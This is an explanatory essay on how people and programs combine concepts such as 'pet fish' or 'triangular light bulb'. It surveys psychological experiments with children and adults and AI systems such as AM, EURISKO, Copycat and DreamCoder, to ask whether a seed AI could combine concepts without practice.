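- **Plausibility.** The features have to fit together as they do in known things. An angel pig should have wings on its torso, not on its tail, because wings usually grow near the centre of gravity.
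- **Informativeness.** The phrase has to add something. Nobody would use "bed pencil" to mean a pencil made of wood.

Of the three, informativeness would be the easiest for a seed AI to reason out, because it follows from the assumption that the speaker had some purpose in adding the word "bed". The other two are easy to state as principles, but applying them requires knowing a lot about cacti, other plants, wings and pigs. Even an AI that ranked all the readings perfectly would need to know something about the speaker or the situation to tell which one was intended.

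### Fodor and Lepore's objection

Every account so far except the simple overlap rule treats concepts as collections of typical features or remembered examples. Some philosophers think this is a mistake. In *The red Herring and the pet fish* (1996), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore discuss what they call the Standard Objection. People can form and understand an unlimited number of new concepts, and Fodor and Lepore argue that this is possible only if concepts are compositional, meaning that the content of a complex concept depends only on its parts and how they are put together. But prototypes aren't compositional. Hampton (2017), restating the argument, notes that the typical pet fish is not simply the typical pet joined to the typical fish. According to the objection, concepts therefore can't be prototypes.

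Prototypes fail to combine even in an ordinary phrase like "pet fish", but one reply is that such failures are too unusual to matter much. Fodor and Lepore attribute to Osherson and Smith, and to the linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee, the view that the failures occur mainly in rather exotic cases, which any theory would find difficult. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, agree that prototypes are not strictly compositional, but maintain that they can still explain what compositional concepts are supposed to explain. On this view, people understand a new phrase by starting from the prototypes of its parts, and may also draw on what they know about the world.

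Fodor and Lepore's position makes the middle version look almost trivially true. If a complex concept depends only on its parts and a rule, then anyone who has "pet", "fish" and the rule already has "pet fish". But they can have the concept in this sense without knowing that pet fish tend to be small and live in tanks. Someone who asks an AI to picture a pet fish, or a triangular light bulb, wants it to have that kind of knowledge too. The two sides disagree about whether this knowledge is part of the concept, but they agree that it can't be worked out from the typical pet and the typical fish.

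### The Harvard-educated carpenter

Some attributes of a combination belong to neither part, and psychologists call these emergent attributes. Living in a tank is one for pet fish. The rounded edges of Yudkowsky's triangular bulb are another, because triangles have sharp corners and an ordinary bulb has no edges to round. People may know about the tank from seeing pet fish, but they can't have learned about the bulb's edges that way.

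In 1990 Ziva Kunda, Dale Miller and Theresa Claire published four studies of how people combine social categories that seem to conflict, such as "Harvard-educated" and "carpenter". Descriptions of someone in both categories included emergent attributes, which people didn't use for either category alone. According to Hampton and colleagues, these attributes focused on why a person with a Harvard education would work as a carpenter and what kind of carpentry would result. A participant might suppose, for instance, that the carpenter disliked office life or made expensive furniture by hand. Causal reasoning was most common for the combinations that people found most surprising. Similarly, *The composition of category conjunctions*, by Hutter and Crisp, found that people relied less on the two categories and relatively more on emergent attributes when a combination was unfamiliar.

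This is the best evidence from psychology that reasoning can partly replace experience. People seem to reason most about a combination when they have the least experience of it. This may not be the slow, explicit reasoning that a seed AI would use, since the studies looked at people's descriptions and ratings, not the steps that led to them. Nobody checked the descriptions against actual carpenters with Harvard degrees either, so people's explanations made sense to them but may not have been correct.

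The explanations also depend on who is giving them. Hampton and colleagues had people in London imagine belonging to one of two opposed groups, such as socialists and stockbrokers, and then list or rate the traits of a person who belonged to both. When participants took the socialist's point of view, the traits they gave socialists tended not to be the ones they gave "a socialist who is a stockbroker" (the correlation was −0.68). When they took the stockbroker's point of view, the correlation was +0.30. People generally gave the mixed person the more negative traits of the opposing group. Participants who imagined being rugby players and those who imagined being men who knit largely agreed about rugby players, but had opposite views of a man who knits and is also a rugby player. To predict how people will understand such a phrase, a reasoner would have to know whose point of view they are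 taking.

### Rules, knowledge and conventions

*Rules for Conceptual Combination* (Thagard, 1984) sorts the rules for combining prototypes into three kinds, starting with "pure" rules, which use only what the component concepts already contain. To judge what a seed AI could skip, it is more useful to sort the combinations themselves by whether their meaning comes from a rule, knowledge of the world, or convention. Even a perfect reasoner that had unlimited time and made no logical mistakes would know only what it had observed or been told.

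The meaning of "even prime number" follows from the overlap rule, by which the phrase applies to any number that is both even and prime. A perfect reasoner that has the two concepts and this rule can derive what the phrase means and that it applies to exactly one number, 2. Applying to exactly one number is a kind of emergent attribute, since neither "even" nor "prime" alone does so, and the reasoner needs no examples or practice to derive it. The only thing it couldn't derive is which phrases English speakers apply this rule to. It would have to be told, or pick up from other phrases, that they apply it to "even prime number", and it would also have to learn that they don't apply it to "prime minister".

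The rule for combining the two concepts gives only "a hammer made of glass", so the reasoner needs knowledge of the world to work out what to expect of one. If it knows that glass is brittle and that people use hammers to hit nails, it can infer that a glass hammer would probably break at the first blow, and so is more likely to be an ornament or a joke than a tool. It could do this without having met "glass" in any other phrase. A reasoner that didn't know glass is brittle might conclude that a glass hammer would work well. Most of the difficult examples in this literature, including the stone lion, the angel pig and the triangular light bulb, also depend on knowledge of the world.

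The meaning of "guinea pig" is set by convention. The animal is a rodent from South America, but a perfect reasoner that knew all about Guinea and all about pigs would conclude that it was a pig from Guinea. If the reasoner read about a guinea pig in a hutch in a child's bedroom, it might notice that a pig wouldn't fit and guess that the phrase names some small pet. But English speakers could have called the animal almost anything, so the reasoner can't deduce what the phrase means from the two concepts. Someone has to tell it, although being told once may be enough.

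Many conventions are only partly arbitrary. White wine is closer to yellow than to white, so the overlap rule gives the wrong colour. But a reasoner that had seen both common kinds of wine, and knew that people call one red and the other white, could easily match the names to the wines.

Understanding a single phrase can also require all three. A wooden spoon is a spoon made of wood, which follows from a rule. It is usually larger than a teaspoon, which one can perhaps work out from facts about wood and cooking. In British rugby, the team that finishes last "wins the wooden spoon", and a perfect reasoner that had never heard the expression might think the team had done well.

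## Do people learn to combine concepts by trial and error?

The question about seed AI assumes that people learn to combine concepts through years of practice. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption by giving children and adults combinations they can't have met before, usually made from invented objects or words. If people learn mainly by trial and error, they should do badly on such combinations until someone corrects them.

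### Two screens in a row

In *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood*, Piantadosi and Aslin (2016) taught 21 children aged about three and a half to four and a half how certain screens change a cartoon car. Each car had a pattern of dots or stars, in red or blue. The pattern turned red behind a red screen and turned into stars behind a screen with stars. The children predicted how the car would look by choosing from four pictures, then learned whether they were right. They practised until they got five out of six right in a block.

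In the test, the car passed behind two screens before the children saw it again. They had never practised this, and nobody told them whether their answers were correct. Guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time. A child who applied only one screen's change would always be wrong when both screens changed the car. The children were right 50% of the time when the colour changed before the pattern, and 55% when the pattern changed first. They did about as well with single screens, so combining two changes added little difficulty.

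The children did no better than guessing when both screens changed the same feature. For example, they couldn't reliably work out that a red car going behind a blue screen and then a red one should come out red. Piantadosi and Aslin suspect a memory limit, in which the second colour change interferes with storing the first. The children's mistakes fit this explanation, since wrong answers were more likely to include the second screen's change than the first's.

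The combinations the children managed were also the simplest kind. A car that has passed a red screen and a star screen has red stars, whichever screen came first. A child could find it with the overlap rule that works for "black cat", by looking for the picture that is both red and starry. Piantadosi and Aslin acknowledge that the children may have combined constraints this way, and call their evidence suggestive, not definitive. They also point out that the children may have needed instruction or experience to learn about combining before the experiment. The experiment shows only that whatever the children had learned was general enough to work with new changes.

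### Tall pimwits

"Tall" is a stricter test because its meaning depends on the noun, as the meaning of "small" does in "small elephant". Children might use "tall" correctly without knowing this if they had memorised "tall tree" and "tall man" as whole phrases. Barner and Snedeker (2008), in *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition*, ruled this out by inventing the noun. In four experiments with 80 four-year-olds, they showed the children a row of pink cylinders with faces, called them "pimwits", and asked for the tall ones or the short ones. The nine basic pimwits were 1 to 9 inches high, and some children saw four extra objects among them.

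| Objects in the row | Average height of the shortest pimwit that children called tall |
|---|---|
| Nine pimwits | 7.19 inches |
| Nine pimwits and four short ones | 5.44 inches |
| Nine pimwits and four tall ones | 8.44 inches |
| Nine pimwits and four short silver objects called "tulvers" | 6.89 inches |
| Nine pimwits and the same silver objects, also called "pimwits" | 5.69 inches |

The children raised or lowered the cut-off to suit the group. They ignored the silver objects when these had a different name, but took them into account when they were also called pimwits. So they used the noun to decide what to compare each object with, as adults do when they use "tall". They did this without any correction, after only a brief look at the pimwits.

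The experiment separates the rule for combining "tall" with a noun from the facts needed to apply it. By age four, the children already had the rule. They lacked only the usual height of a pimwit, which they could see for themselves. A seed AI that had the rule and could measure the objects would be in the same position.

The children were less reliable with "short". Twenty-one of the 80 did not call the shortest object short, although every child who was asked could say which of two pimwits was shorter. Some insisted that the smallest ones were "little" instead. The 21 children may not have fully learned the word, or they may have thought that something so squat doesn't count as short. Either way, their difficulty seems to have come from their concept of "short", not from a general inability to combine adjectives with nouns.

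It is still unclear where the rule comes from. Barner and Snedeker describe two possibilities. Children may assume from the start that an adjective like "tall" divides a group at some standard height, or they may work out that there is a standard from hearing people call particular men and trees tall. To test this, Barner and Snedeker suggest telling very young children that the tallest three-quarters of several kinds of thing are "tall". If children learn the standard from examples, they should then call three-quarters of the pimwits tall as well.

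*Origins of numbers* describes an experiment with number words that had a similar result. Children aged four to six heard phrases such as "one gobi house" while looking at a set of three, and from this alone they learned that "gobi" meant three. They immediately understood "two gobi" as six.

### Infants

Testing younger children could show whether they can combine concepts before they have had most of the experience that might teach them to. Infants can't answer questions, so researchers often measure how long an infant looks at an outcome, on the assumption that infants look longer at what surprises them.

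Piantadosi, Palmeri and Aslin (2018), in *Limits on composition of conceptual operations in 9-month-olds*, adapted the idea behind the screen experiment to nine-month-olds. They showed the infants two hidden changes, one at a time, and then both changes to one object. Unlike the preschoolers, the infants did not seem to expect the combined result. In a second experiment, they could keep track of two changes that were not combined. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that infants have trouble updating their idea of a hidden object more than once.

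*Compositional Thought Before Compositional Language* (Zhu, Bergelson and Snedeker, 2026), a newer study, reaches a more optimistic conclusion on weaker evidence. It tested infants of 9 to 11 months over Zoom, 16 in one experiment and 32 in another. The infants learned about two actions, one that pushed an object to the other side and one that smashed whatever was on the smasher's side. The order matters because an object pushed under the smasher and then struck should break, while an object pushed there after the blow should be intact. In both experiments, the infants' reactions to a broken or intact object depended on the order of the actions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people can combine thoughts before they learn a language that combines words.

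The supporting information for their poster weakens this conclusion. When the smash came first, 24 infants looked longer at the wrong outcome, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 90 times. But these infants could ignore the smash, because it had hit nothing. When the push came first, they had to remember the object's new position to predict the effect of the blow. In that condition 39 infants, including a group from a third experiment, showed no clear difference in looking time. Zhu and colleagues note that this is the condition that requires genuine composition. Adults were also slower in this condition, so the infants' failure may reflect the effort of remembering the position.

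Children appear to manage something similar a few months later. In *Function composition in human infants*, Pomiechowska, Teglas and Kovacs tested 48 infants aged 15 months with a tool that had two handles. One handle turned the object inside into a different kind of object, and the other duplicated it. The infants combined the two functions spontaneously. If the results at nine and 15 months are both right, the ability develops or becomes usable well before a child can talk in sentences. Children that young have had little time to practice with phrases, but plenty of time to watch objects move, break and disappear behind other things.

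### Egg bags and cheese fish

Experience seems to play a larger role in noun compounds such as "egg bag". Children learning English start making these compounds very early. *How the parts relate to the whole* (Krott, Gagne and Nicoladis, 2009) reviews earlier research in which two-year-olds invented names such as "cup egg" for a boiled egg. It cites work by Eve Clark, Susan Gelman and Nancy Lane from 1985, among others, as evidence that children of two or three know which noun names the thing and which describes it. By two and a half, children also seem to understand that the two nouns are related in some way.

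Compounds are much rarer in French and Hebrew, and children who speak these languages start inventing them at about five, though they do well in comprehension tests from about three. This suggests that children learn the pattern earlier when they hear it more often, but the languages also build compounds differently, which may also explain the later start.

Children take longer to learn to choose a sensible relation between the nouns. In a 2003 study by Elena Nicoladis, 35% of three-year-olds and 30% of four-year-olds accepted a compound as the name for two things that were just side by side, such as a dragon next to a box. In another study from the same review, some six-year-olds still explained a "book magazine" as a big magazine and a little book.

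Krott and her coauthors studied how children choose a relation. They asked 27 British children, most of them five years old, to explain 30 new compounds, and analysed the answers of 22 who understood the task. They also tested 36 adults and treated the adults' most common reading of each compound as the expected one. Parents reported which related compounds their child knew. For "egg bag", these might include "sandwich bag" and "lunch bag", which are both bags *for* something.

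The children gave the expected reading for 39.7% of the compounds, and the adults for 70%. The children gave it for 4.2 to 4.5 compounds out of ten when familiar compounds with the same second noun pointed to that reading, and for 3.2 otherwise. Familiar compounds with the same first noun, such as "egg cup", had a weaker effect that didn't show up in every analysis. Adults relied mainly on the first noun, as the frequency account of noun compounds predicts.

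This is the best evidence among these studies that earlier combinations influence later ones, but the effect is modest and has another possible explanation. A child who knows "sandwich bag", "lunch bag" and "shopping bag" has met several phrases with the same pattern, but also knows a lot about bags, and that knowledge alone would suggest that an egg bag is for holding eggs. The researchers compared what children already knew and didn't teach them anything, so they couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

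Frequency doesn't fully explain how children interpret compounds, either. "For" was by far the most common relation in recorded conversations with British children, accounting for about 41% of compounds. But children gave the expected reading 40.9% of the time when it was "for", and 59.1% when it was "has", as in a muffin that has chocolate in it. *Children's preference for HAS and LOCATED relations* (Krott, Gagne and Nicoladis, 2009) found a similar bias with invented objects. Two- and three-year-olds preferred to interpret "kig donka" as a donka that has a kig or is near one, rather than a donka used for kigs. Five-year-olds and adults had no preference. The younger children may be drawn to relations they can see.

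Some of the five-year-olds' mistakes in the first study involved the rule. In 18.5% of their answers, they swapped the roles of the two nouns. For example, one child said that "cheese fish" was cheese made out of fish. Other answers followed the rule but ignored facts about the world. One child explained "fire foil" as foil made out of fire, while an adult thought of foil for making fire. More practice with compounds might help with the first kind of mistake, but avoiding the second requires knowing, or remembering, what fire is.

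### Adults and an invented language

Adults have already had their learning period, so they can show how much new practice a skilled combiner needs. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, gave 30 people an artificial language whose instructions produce rows of coloured circles. The meanings of some words were single colours. For one participant, "dax" might be red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three other words did something to the colours around them:

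- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" gives red, red, red.
- "Blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, so "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red.

The participants saw two examples of each of these words and practised reproducing them, with correction. They then interpreted new instructions without correction, while the examples stayed on the screen. Those who passed the attention checks got 84.3% right on average. In a final stage, they had to combine the words. To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", for instance, they first worked out "wif blicket dax" and then put blue in front of the result. The 20 people whose data were included got 76% of these complex instructions right, and 72.5% of those longer than any example they had studied.

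Many of the errors followed a pattern. In 24.4% of all errors, people translated each word into exactly one circle, as if "fep" were just another colour. In 23.3% of the errors on instructions with "kiki", they joined the two parts but forgot to reverse them. Lake and colleagues suspected that people had brought these assumptions to the task, and tested this by giving 29 other people new instructions with no examples. Of these, 17 gave every word its own colour and kept the colours in the order of the words.

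These assumptions about how a language is likely to work help people learn from very few examples because they rule out most of the possible meanings in advance. A reasoner without them would have to consider many more possibilities. They may come from decades of speaking a language, although the experiments don't show where they come from. The participants had the examples in front of them and could think before answering, so this is probably the closest human counterpart to a seed AI reasoning out how unfamiliar concepts combine. The task has since become a test for machines as well, and *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes a neural network that Lake and Baroni trained to solve it.

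### Practice, knowledge and memory

A five-year-old combines concepts better than a two-year-old, but also has more knowledge, a larger vocabulary, and better memory and attention. Any of these could explain the improvement. Several of the failures described above look like failures of memory. For example, the preschoolers who could not follow two changes of colour could follow a change of colour and a change of pattern, so they could combine changes in principle.

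The age at which children succeed also depends heavily on the task. *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings* mentions an experiment in which only children aged seven and a half or older could predict the result of two successive changes to a picture, and attributes this to the number of changes they had to memorise. In the paper's own drawing task, kindergarteners and first graders had to continue curves such as a wave that grows steadily taller. Nearly half of them combined the wave and the growth correctly without training.

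Children can also have an ability and still fail a test of it because of the way they listen. Barner and Snedeker recount a study in which four- and five-year-olds had to find "the second green ball" in a row. If the second ball in the row was green, they tended to pick it, even when it was the first green one, because they narrowed down the choice as they heard each word. In a later study, five- and six-year-olds whose eyes were covered while they listened got it right.

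Infants may fail at tasks that require combining concepts because their concepts are still unstable. According to *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills*, young infants have less distinct categories than older children and have more trouble retrieving them. Even infants who can't yet talk can solve some of these tasks when an adult points at the object or shows them a picture of it. In such cases the child needs a better grasp of the individual concepts rather than more practice at combining them.

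To isolate the effect of practice, researchers could teach two groups of children the same new adjectives and nouns. One group would then practise combining some of them, while the other spent the same time on the single words. If only the first group did well on new pairs, practice at combining would be the likely cause. None of the studies above did this. Even in such a study, both groups would have heard thousands of ordinary phrases at home. Researchers can't prevent that, although they can remove every adjective-noun phrase from a neural network's training.

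By the age of four, children can handle many new combinations of concepts without having practised them. It is unknown whether they first needed practice with other combinations to be able to do this. The results are therefore compatible with the middle version of the claim, that such practice is unnecessary, but do not establish it.

"Trial and error" also poorly describes most of what these children did, since they did not try one reading after another until an adult approved. In the tests they usually got no feedback, and outside the laboratory they can learn from correct examples, as when a parent hands over a lunch bag and calls it that. A child may still learn from errors it never voices, by expecting one thing on hearing "lunch bag" and then seeing another. This would resemble a language model's pretraining more than reinforcement learning.

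### How many words a child hears

*Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* contrasts infants, who generalise from little input, with large models that need massive collections of text to reach similar abilities. The number of words children hear varies greatly between families, but at a reasonable round figure of 15,000 a day, a child hears about 27 million words by the age of five and about 110 million by 20.

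Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish how much text they train on. But Alibaba, which releases many of its models openly, reported in 2025 that it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or a million times as many as the five-year-old has heard.

The ratio overstates how much more practice a model needs at combining concepts. The model also has to learn dozens of languages, programming, law and chemistry from the same text, and its training continues after it can understand "square plate". It also has to learn from text much of what a child learns by looking at plates and handling them.

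The child's 27 million words also provide considerable practice. If only one word in a hundred were an adjective followed by the noun it describes, the child would have heard 270,000 such phrases by age five, often with the thing in view.

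## What happened when programs combined concepts by explicit rules?

Unlike a child, a program can start with ready-made concepts and written rules for combining them, without any practice. Several programs have done so since the 1970s. They are the most direct tests of the middle version of the claim, that having the concepts is enough.

The best-known such program is AM, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford for his doctorate. He set out to show that a program could find interesting mathematics without a particular problem to solve (Lenat, 1976, *AM*). AM started with 115 simple concepts, such as "set", "union" and "equality", but no concept of number. Lenat guided it with about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to try in a given situation.

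Mathematics suits such a program because the meaning of a combination such as "even prime number" follows from definitions alone.

### How AM made new concepts

AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots, such as its definition, examples, generalisations and estimated worth. Most slots were empty at the start. AM repeatedly picked a slot and used the relevant heuristics to fill it or check its contents. Some heuristics also created new concepts, using a small number of methods.

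| Method | Example from AM |
|---|---|
| Weaken a definition | "Equal" becomes "the same size" |
| Restrict an operation | Addition in which every number must be prime |
| Use the same input twice | Multiplication becomes squaring |
| Reverse an operation | Squaring becomes taking the square root |
| Repeat an operation | Repeated addition becomes multiplication |
| Take the overlap of two concepts | Primes that are also the sum of two primes in only one way |

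Each concept in AM was defined by a short Lisp program, so AM could run a new definition on examples immediately. In Lenat's illustration, AM tests 244 random pairs of lists for equality and finds that only two pairs are equal. One of AM's heuristics is to weaken any condition that is rarely met, so AM plans to look for generalisations of equality. It rates the reason for doing so at 363, three times the 242 failures divided by the two successes. This is still trial and error, though it is fast and needs no teacher.

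### Choosing what to do next

AM kept its possible tasks on a list called the agenda, which could hold hundreds or thousands of them. Each task came with reasons for doing it, and the heuristic that proposed the task rated each reason from 0 to 1,000. AM used these ratings to calculate each task's priority and carried out the task with the highest priority.

Suppose the task of checking the examples of prime numbers has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. AM adds the squares of the ratings (420,000), takes the square root (about 648) and divides by 1,000, which gives 0.648. It then takes a weighted average of the worth of the action (20%), the slot (30%) and the concept (50%). If these are worth 100, 700 and 800, the average is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. The priority is 0.648 × 630, or about 408.

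Lenat had no theoretical justification for this formula, and the exact numbers mattered little. When he gave all the starting concepts the same worth, AM made the same major discoveries but took about three times as long. Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks also slowed it about threefold. But when he equalised the starting worths, kept every poor task on the agenda and let AM pick any task at random, it became at least a hundred times slower and produced mostly worthless concepts. AM could always combine concepts by rule, but its success depended on having good reasons to prefer some combinations to others.

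### From equality to prime numbers

In its best run, AM weakened "equal" to "the same size", meaning having equally many members. It then searched for a standard form that all collections of the same size would share, and arrived at collections containing only copies of the symbol T. These can serve as numbers, with three Ts standing for 3.

Operations on collections then became arithmetic, and joining two collections became addition. AM reached multiplication in four different ways and, because all four gave the same results, raised the worth it assigned to multiplication. Reversing multiplication gave every way of writing a number as a product. For 12, these are 12 itself, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. AM then merged the factors in these products to obtain the concept "divisors of a number".

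One of AM's heuristics was to look at the inputs for which an operation gives extreme results, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors, and only the number 1 with one. It found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors, such as 13, and created a concept for them, which Lenat named primes. It also found that numbers with three divisors, such as 49, were always squares of numbers with two divisors. AM calculated that this was unlikely to be a coincidence and raised the worth of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. It later conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, which is a central theorem of number theory, but it had no way to prove it.

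A whole run took about an hour of computer time, and nobody had trained AM on similar problems. Lenat writes that AM received no help during this run, but in his log, the user gives AM procedures for computing square roots, factorisations and divisors.

Of the roughly 200 concepts AM created, Lenat considered about 25 significant and about 100 more acceptable. The other 60 or 70 were worthless. AM spent time on the set of even primes, whose only member is 2, and at one point it kept composing the operation "compose" with itself.

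### Where AM stopped

AM did worse the further it got from its starting concepts. It could create concepts such as "prime" but not good heuristics for working with them, so it fell back on heuristics that were too general. For numbers, it often had to use rules that Lenat had written for objects of any kind.

In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat concludes from this that heuristics are "compiled hindsight", which weakens AM as evidence for reasoning without experience. He had taken AM's heuristics from his own mathematical training and from books about how mathematicians work. AM needed no practice at choosing promising combinations because its heuristics already contained what mathematicians had learned by practice.

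### EURISKO and its heuristics about heuristics

Lenat built a second program, EURISKO, to discover the heuristics that AM had lacked. It treated each heuristic as a concept, so it could apply heuristics to each other and to themselves. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that this rarely worked at first, because small changes to the Lisp code of a useful heuristic almost always made it useless. He therefore divided each heuristic into dozens of slots, for its conditions, actions, past performance and so on. A change to one slot then usually produced a new heuristic that at least made sense.

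In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. One heuristic was that before using the reverse of an operation even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute that reverse. EURISKO generalized this from cases such as multiplication, which was quick, while finding all the factors of a number was slow. But it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

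EURISKO did better at Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, such as "armor" and "missile". EURISKO then simulated battles between fleets and looked for differences between the winner and the loser. It proposed several design rules that could explain the win and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one fit, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. It learned, for example, that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Its fleet won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

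These wins took a lot of practice. EURISKO spent 1,300 hours of computing on the game, and each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. Lenat reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of running, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40%.

For a seed AI, EURISKO's failure to improve its own control procedure matters more than its victories. Lenat had stored the procedure in the same form as the program's other concepts so that EURISKO could improve it. But EURISKO's changes always introduced bugs, which Lenat blamed on its inadequate understanding of programming and of how learning works.

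### Why AM worked at all

The trouble with changing heuristics led Lenat to a new explanation of AM's success. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which he wrote with John Seely Brown, argues that this success depended on a close fit between Lisp and mathematics. AM worked by altering short pieces of Lisp code, and a small change to the code for one useful mathematical concept often produced code for another. For example, the code for multiplication takes two inputs, *x* and *y*. If AM replaced *y* with *x*, the code computed squares.

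On this account, the language had already partly determined which combinations would make sense. A seed AI would need to represent "triangular" and "light bulb" similarly well, so that small changes to its concept of a bulb usually produced another possible bulb.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, doubted that Lenat's program worked as he had described. They accepted that its performance was impressive but found its techniques too obscure to be a good basis for further research. They found gaps and inconsistencies in Lenat's thesis, and questioned how some of the rules really worked. If AM's success depended on details hidden in its code, its discoveries are weak evidence of what simple rules can do.

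Lenat agreed with their general point and admitted that parts of the thesis were sloppy. He had often merged several rules into one large piece of code, so AM really had about 150 rules, some of them very big. But he maintained that the agenda worked as he had described, and that the complexity was in the rules. He also said that AM drew a fundamental part of its power from writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. His reply answers the charge that AM's control procedure was more complicated than the thesis claimed, but it confirms that the short English versions of the rules left out something important.

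Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had followed it up with studies of why it succeeded and failed. Lenat made a start by experimenting with the agenda, but he put off systematically removing heuristics to see what AM could no longer discover. That test might have settled much of the dispute.

### Copycat: concepts that change to fit

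Copycat, which Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter developed in the 1980s and early 1990s, is closer to the problem of the triangular light bulb. It lets one concept slide into a related one, much as the triangle becomes a pyramid. It works on puzzles about strings of letters, such as how "xyz" should change if "abc" changes to "abd". The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but no letter comes after z.

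Copycat has a network of a few dozen concepts, including "first", "last", "successor" and "predecessor". The links between them determine how easily one can replace another. Many small procedures, run in a partly random order, build a description of the puzzle. When the obvious rule fails, Copycat may replace "last" with "first" and "successor" with "predecessor". It then changes the first letter to its predecessor and answers "wyz", a mirror image of the original change. It does this in only a minority of runs. More often, it changes the last letter to d and answers "xyd".

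Copycat can find either answer without training. But its designers chose its concepts and most of the links between them by hand, and it carries nothing over from one puzzle to the next. For the light bulb, someone would first have to program in the fact that a triangle can become a pyramid.

### DreamCoder: a library that grows

DreamCoder, a system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, learns many of its own concepts, which are reusable pieces of code. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a cycle of waking and sleep. While awake, the system searches for programs that solve the problems it is given. In one phase of sleep, it finds patterns that recur in the solutions and adds them to its library as new commands. In another, it generates random programs from the library and uses them to train a neural network to predict which commands a problem will need. These predictions make the next search faster.

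Ellis and colleagues applied the system to eight kinds of task. In one, it had to infer how to process lists of numbers from 15 input-output examples per problem. It built a command for finding the *n*th largest number in a list, using simpler commands it had learned earlier. With this command, it took less than ten minutes to find a program that sorts lists. Written in the original commands, the sorting program needs 32 function calls, and the researchers estimated that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

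DreamCoder needed only about a hundred list problems for this, far fewer examples than most neural networks need. But it made up for the small number of problems with a lot of searching, and it practised on combinations it had generated itself. It also needed commands to start from. Starting with only a minimal set of Lisp commands, it solved all 20 programming problems it was given, but this took about a year of processor time, spread over many processors.

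Researchers have since used language models to suggest entries for such libraries. A model trained on a huge amount of code and mathematics can often predict which ideas will be useful, so it relies on experience from pretraining where AM relied on Lenat's. Results from 2025 are mixed. In *ArcMemo*, Ho and colleagues had a model record general ideas from visual puzzles and use them to solve others, which improved its score by 7.5% relative to the same model without the notes. *LLM Library Learning Fails*, by Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, examined LEGO-Prover, a system that collects lemmas (small proved results) for use in later proofs. They found no evidence that it directly reused any of them, and its advantage over simply prompting the model disappeared once they accounted for the computation used. A system may therefore produce many sensible concepts without benefiting from them.

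### Starting concepts, choice and feedback

One of Lenat's experiments is the best evidence here for the middle version. He gave AM about 20 geometry concepts, such as "line" and "angle", but no new heuristics. AM then found the concepts of similar and congruent triangles, so its general rules worked on concepts it had never combined before.

AM still needed the right starting concepts. When Lenat removed "equality", AM never discovered numbers and spent its time on trivial facts about different kinds of collection. This resembles what Yudkowsky calls isolation, a lack of neighbouring concepts. Opacity was less of a problem for AM, because it could alter its own definitions.

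AM also had far more possible combinations than it could try. Even with only one way of joining two concepts, its 115 starting concepts allow 13,225 ordered pairs, and the 300 it had at the end of a run allow 90,000. It carried out only a few hundred tasks. Haase noted in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM's early promise had not led to a generation of automated mathematicians. He then rebuilt Lenat's work in a program called Cyrano, and he considered it central to such systems that each new concept changes the space of possible combinations.

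A seed AI that has to interpret "triangular light bulb" only has to decide how the two concepts fit together, because someone else has already picked them. But it may have more trouble finding out whether it decided well. EURISKO could simulate a battle to find out which fleet won, and DreamCoder could run a program and compare the output with the right answer. A simulation of glass and electricity could show that a pyramid-shaped bulb would work, but a round bulb with a triangle printed on it would work just as well. The AI would need information about people to learn that they usually mean the pyramid.

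## How many examples do neural networks need before they combine what they know?

AM and Copycat started with human-written rules for combining concepts. A neural network usually starts with random weights, and has to learn from examples both what the parts mean and how they go together. Researchers control all of these examples, so they can count how many a network needs, which nobody can do for a child. The networks in this section answer without writing out any reasoning first, so they show how much practice a learner needs when it doesn't deliberate.

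### Thirty parts and a thousand combinations

Suppose lamps vary in colour, shape and material, with ten possible values for each. That makes 30 values but 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. A learner that had to see every combination would need 1,000 examples, while one that could learn the values separately might need only about 30.

If a lamp's price is the sum of an amount for its colour, an amount for its shape and an amount for its material, 28 examples are enough to work out all 1,000 prices. The learner could start with one lamp, then see nine that differ from it only in colour, nine that differ only in shape and nine that differ only in material. A fourth attribute with ten values would add only nine more examples, but would multiply the number of combinations by ten.

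The saving depends on three assumptions:

- **The parts contribute independently.** If some pairs have a price of their own, so that red glass costs more than "red" and "glass" would suggest, the learner may need 271 examples. If every set of three can have its own price, it needs all 1,000.
- **The learner expects the amounts to add up.** The 28 prices also fit countless other rules, and nothing in them shows which rule is right.
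- **The examples connect the parts.** Suppose five of the colours only ever appear with five of the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes. The learner could then add £5 to every colour in one half and take £5 off every shape in that half without changing any price it has seen. It therefore can't know what a lamp with a colour from one half and a shape from the other would cost.

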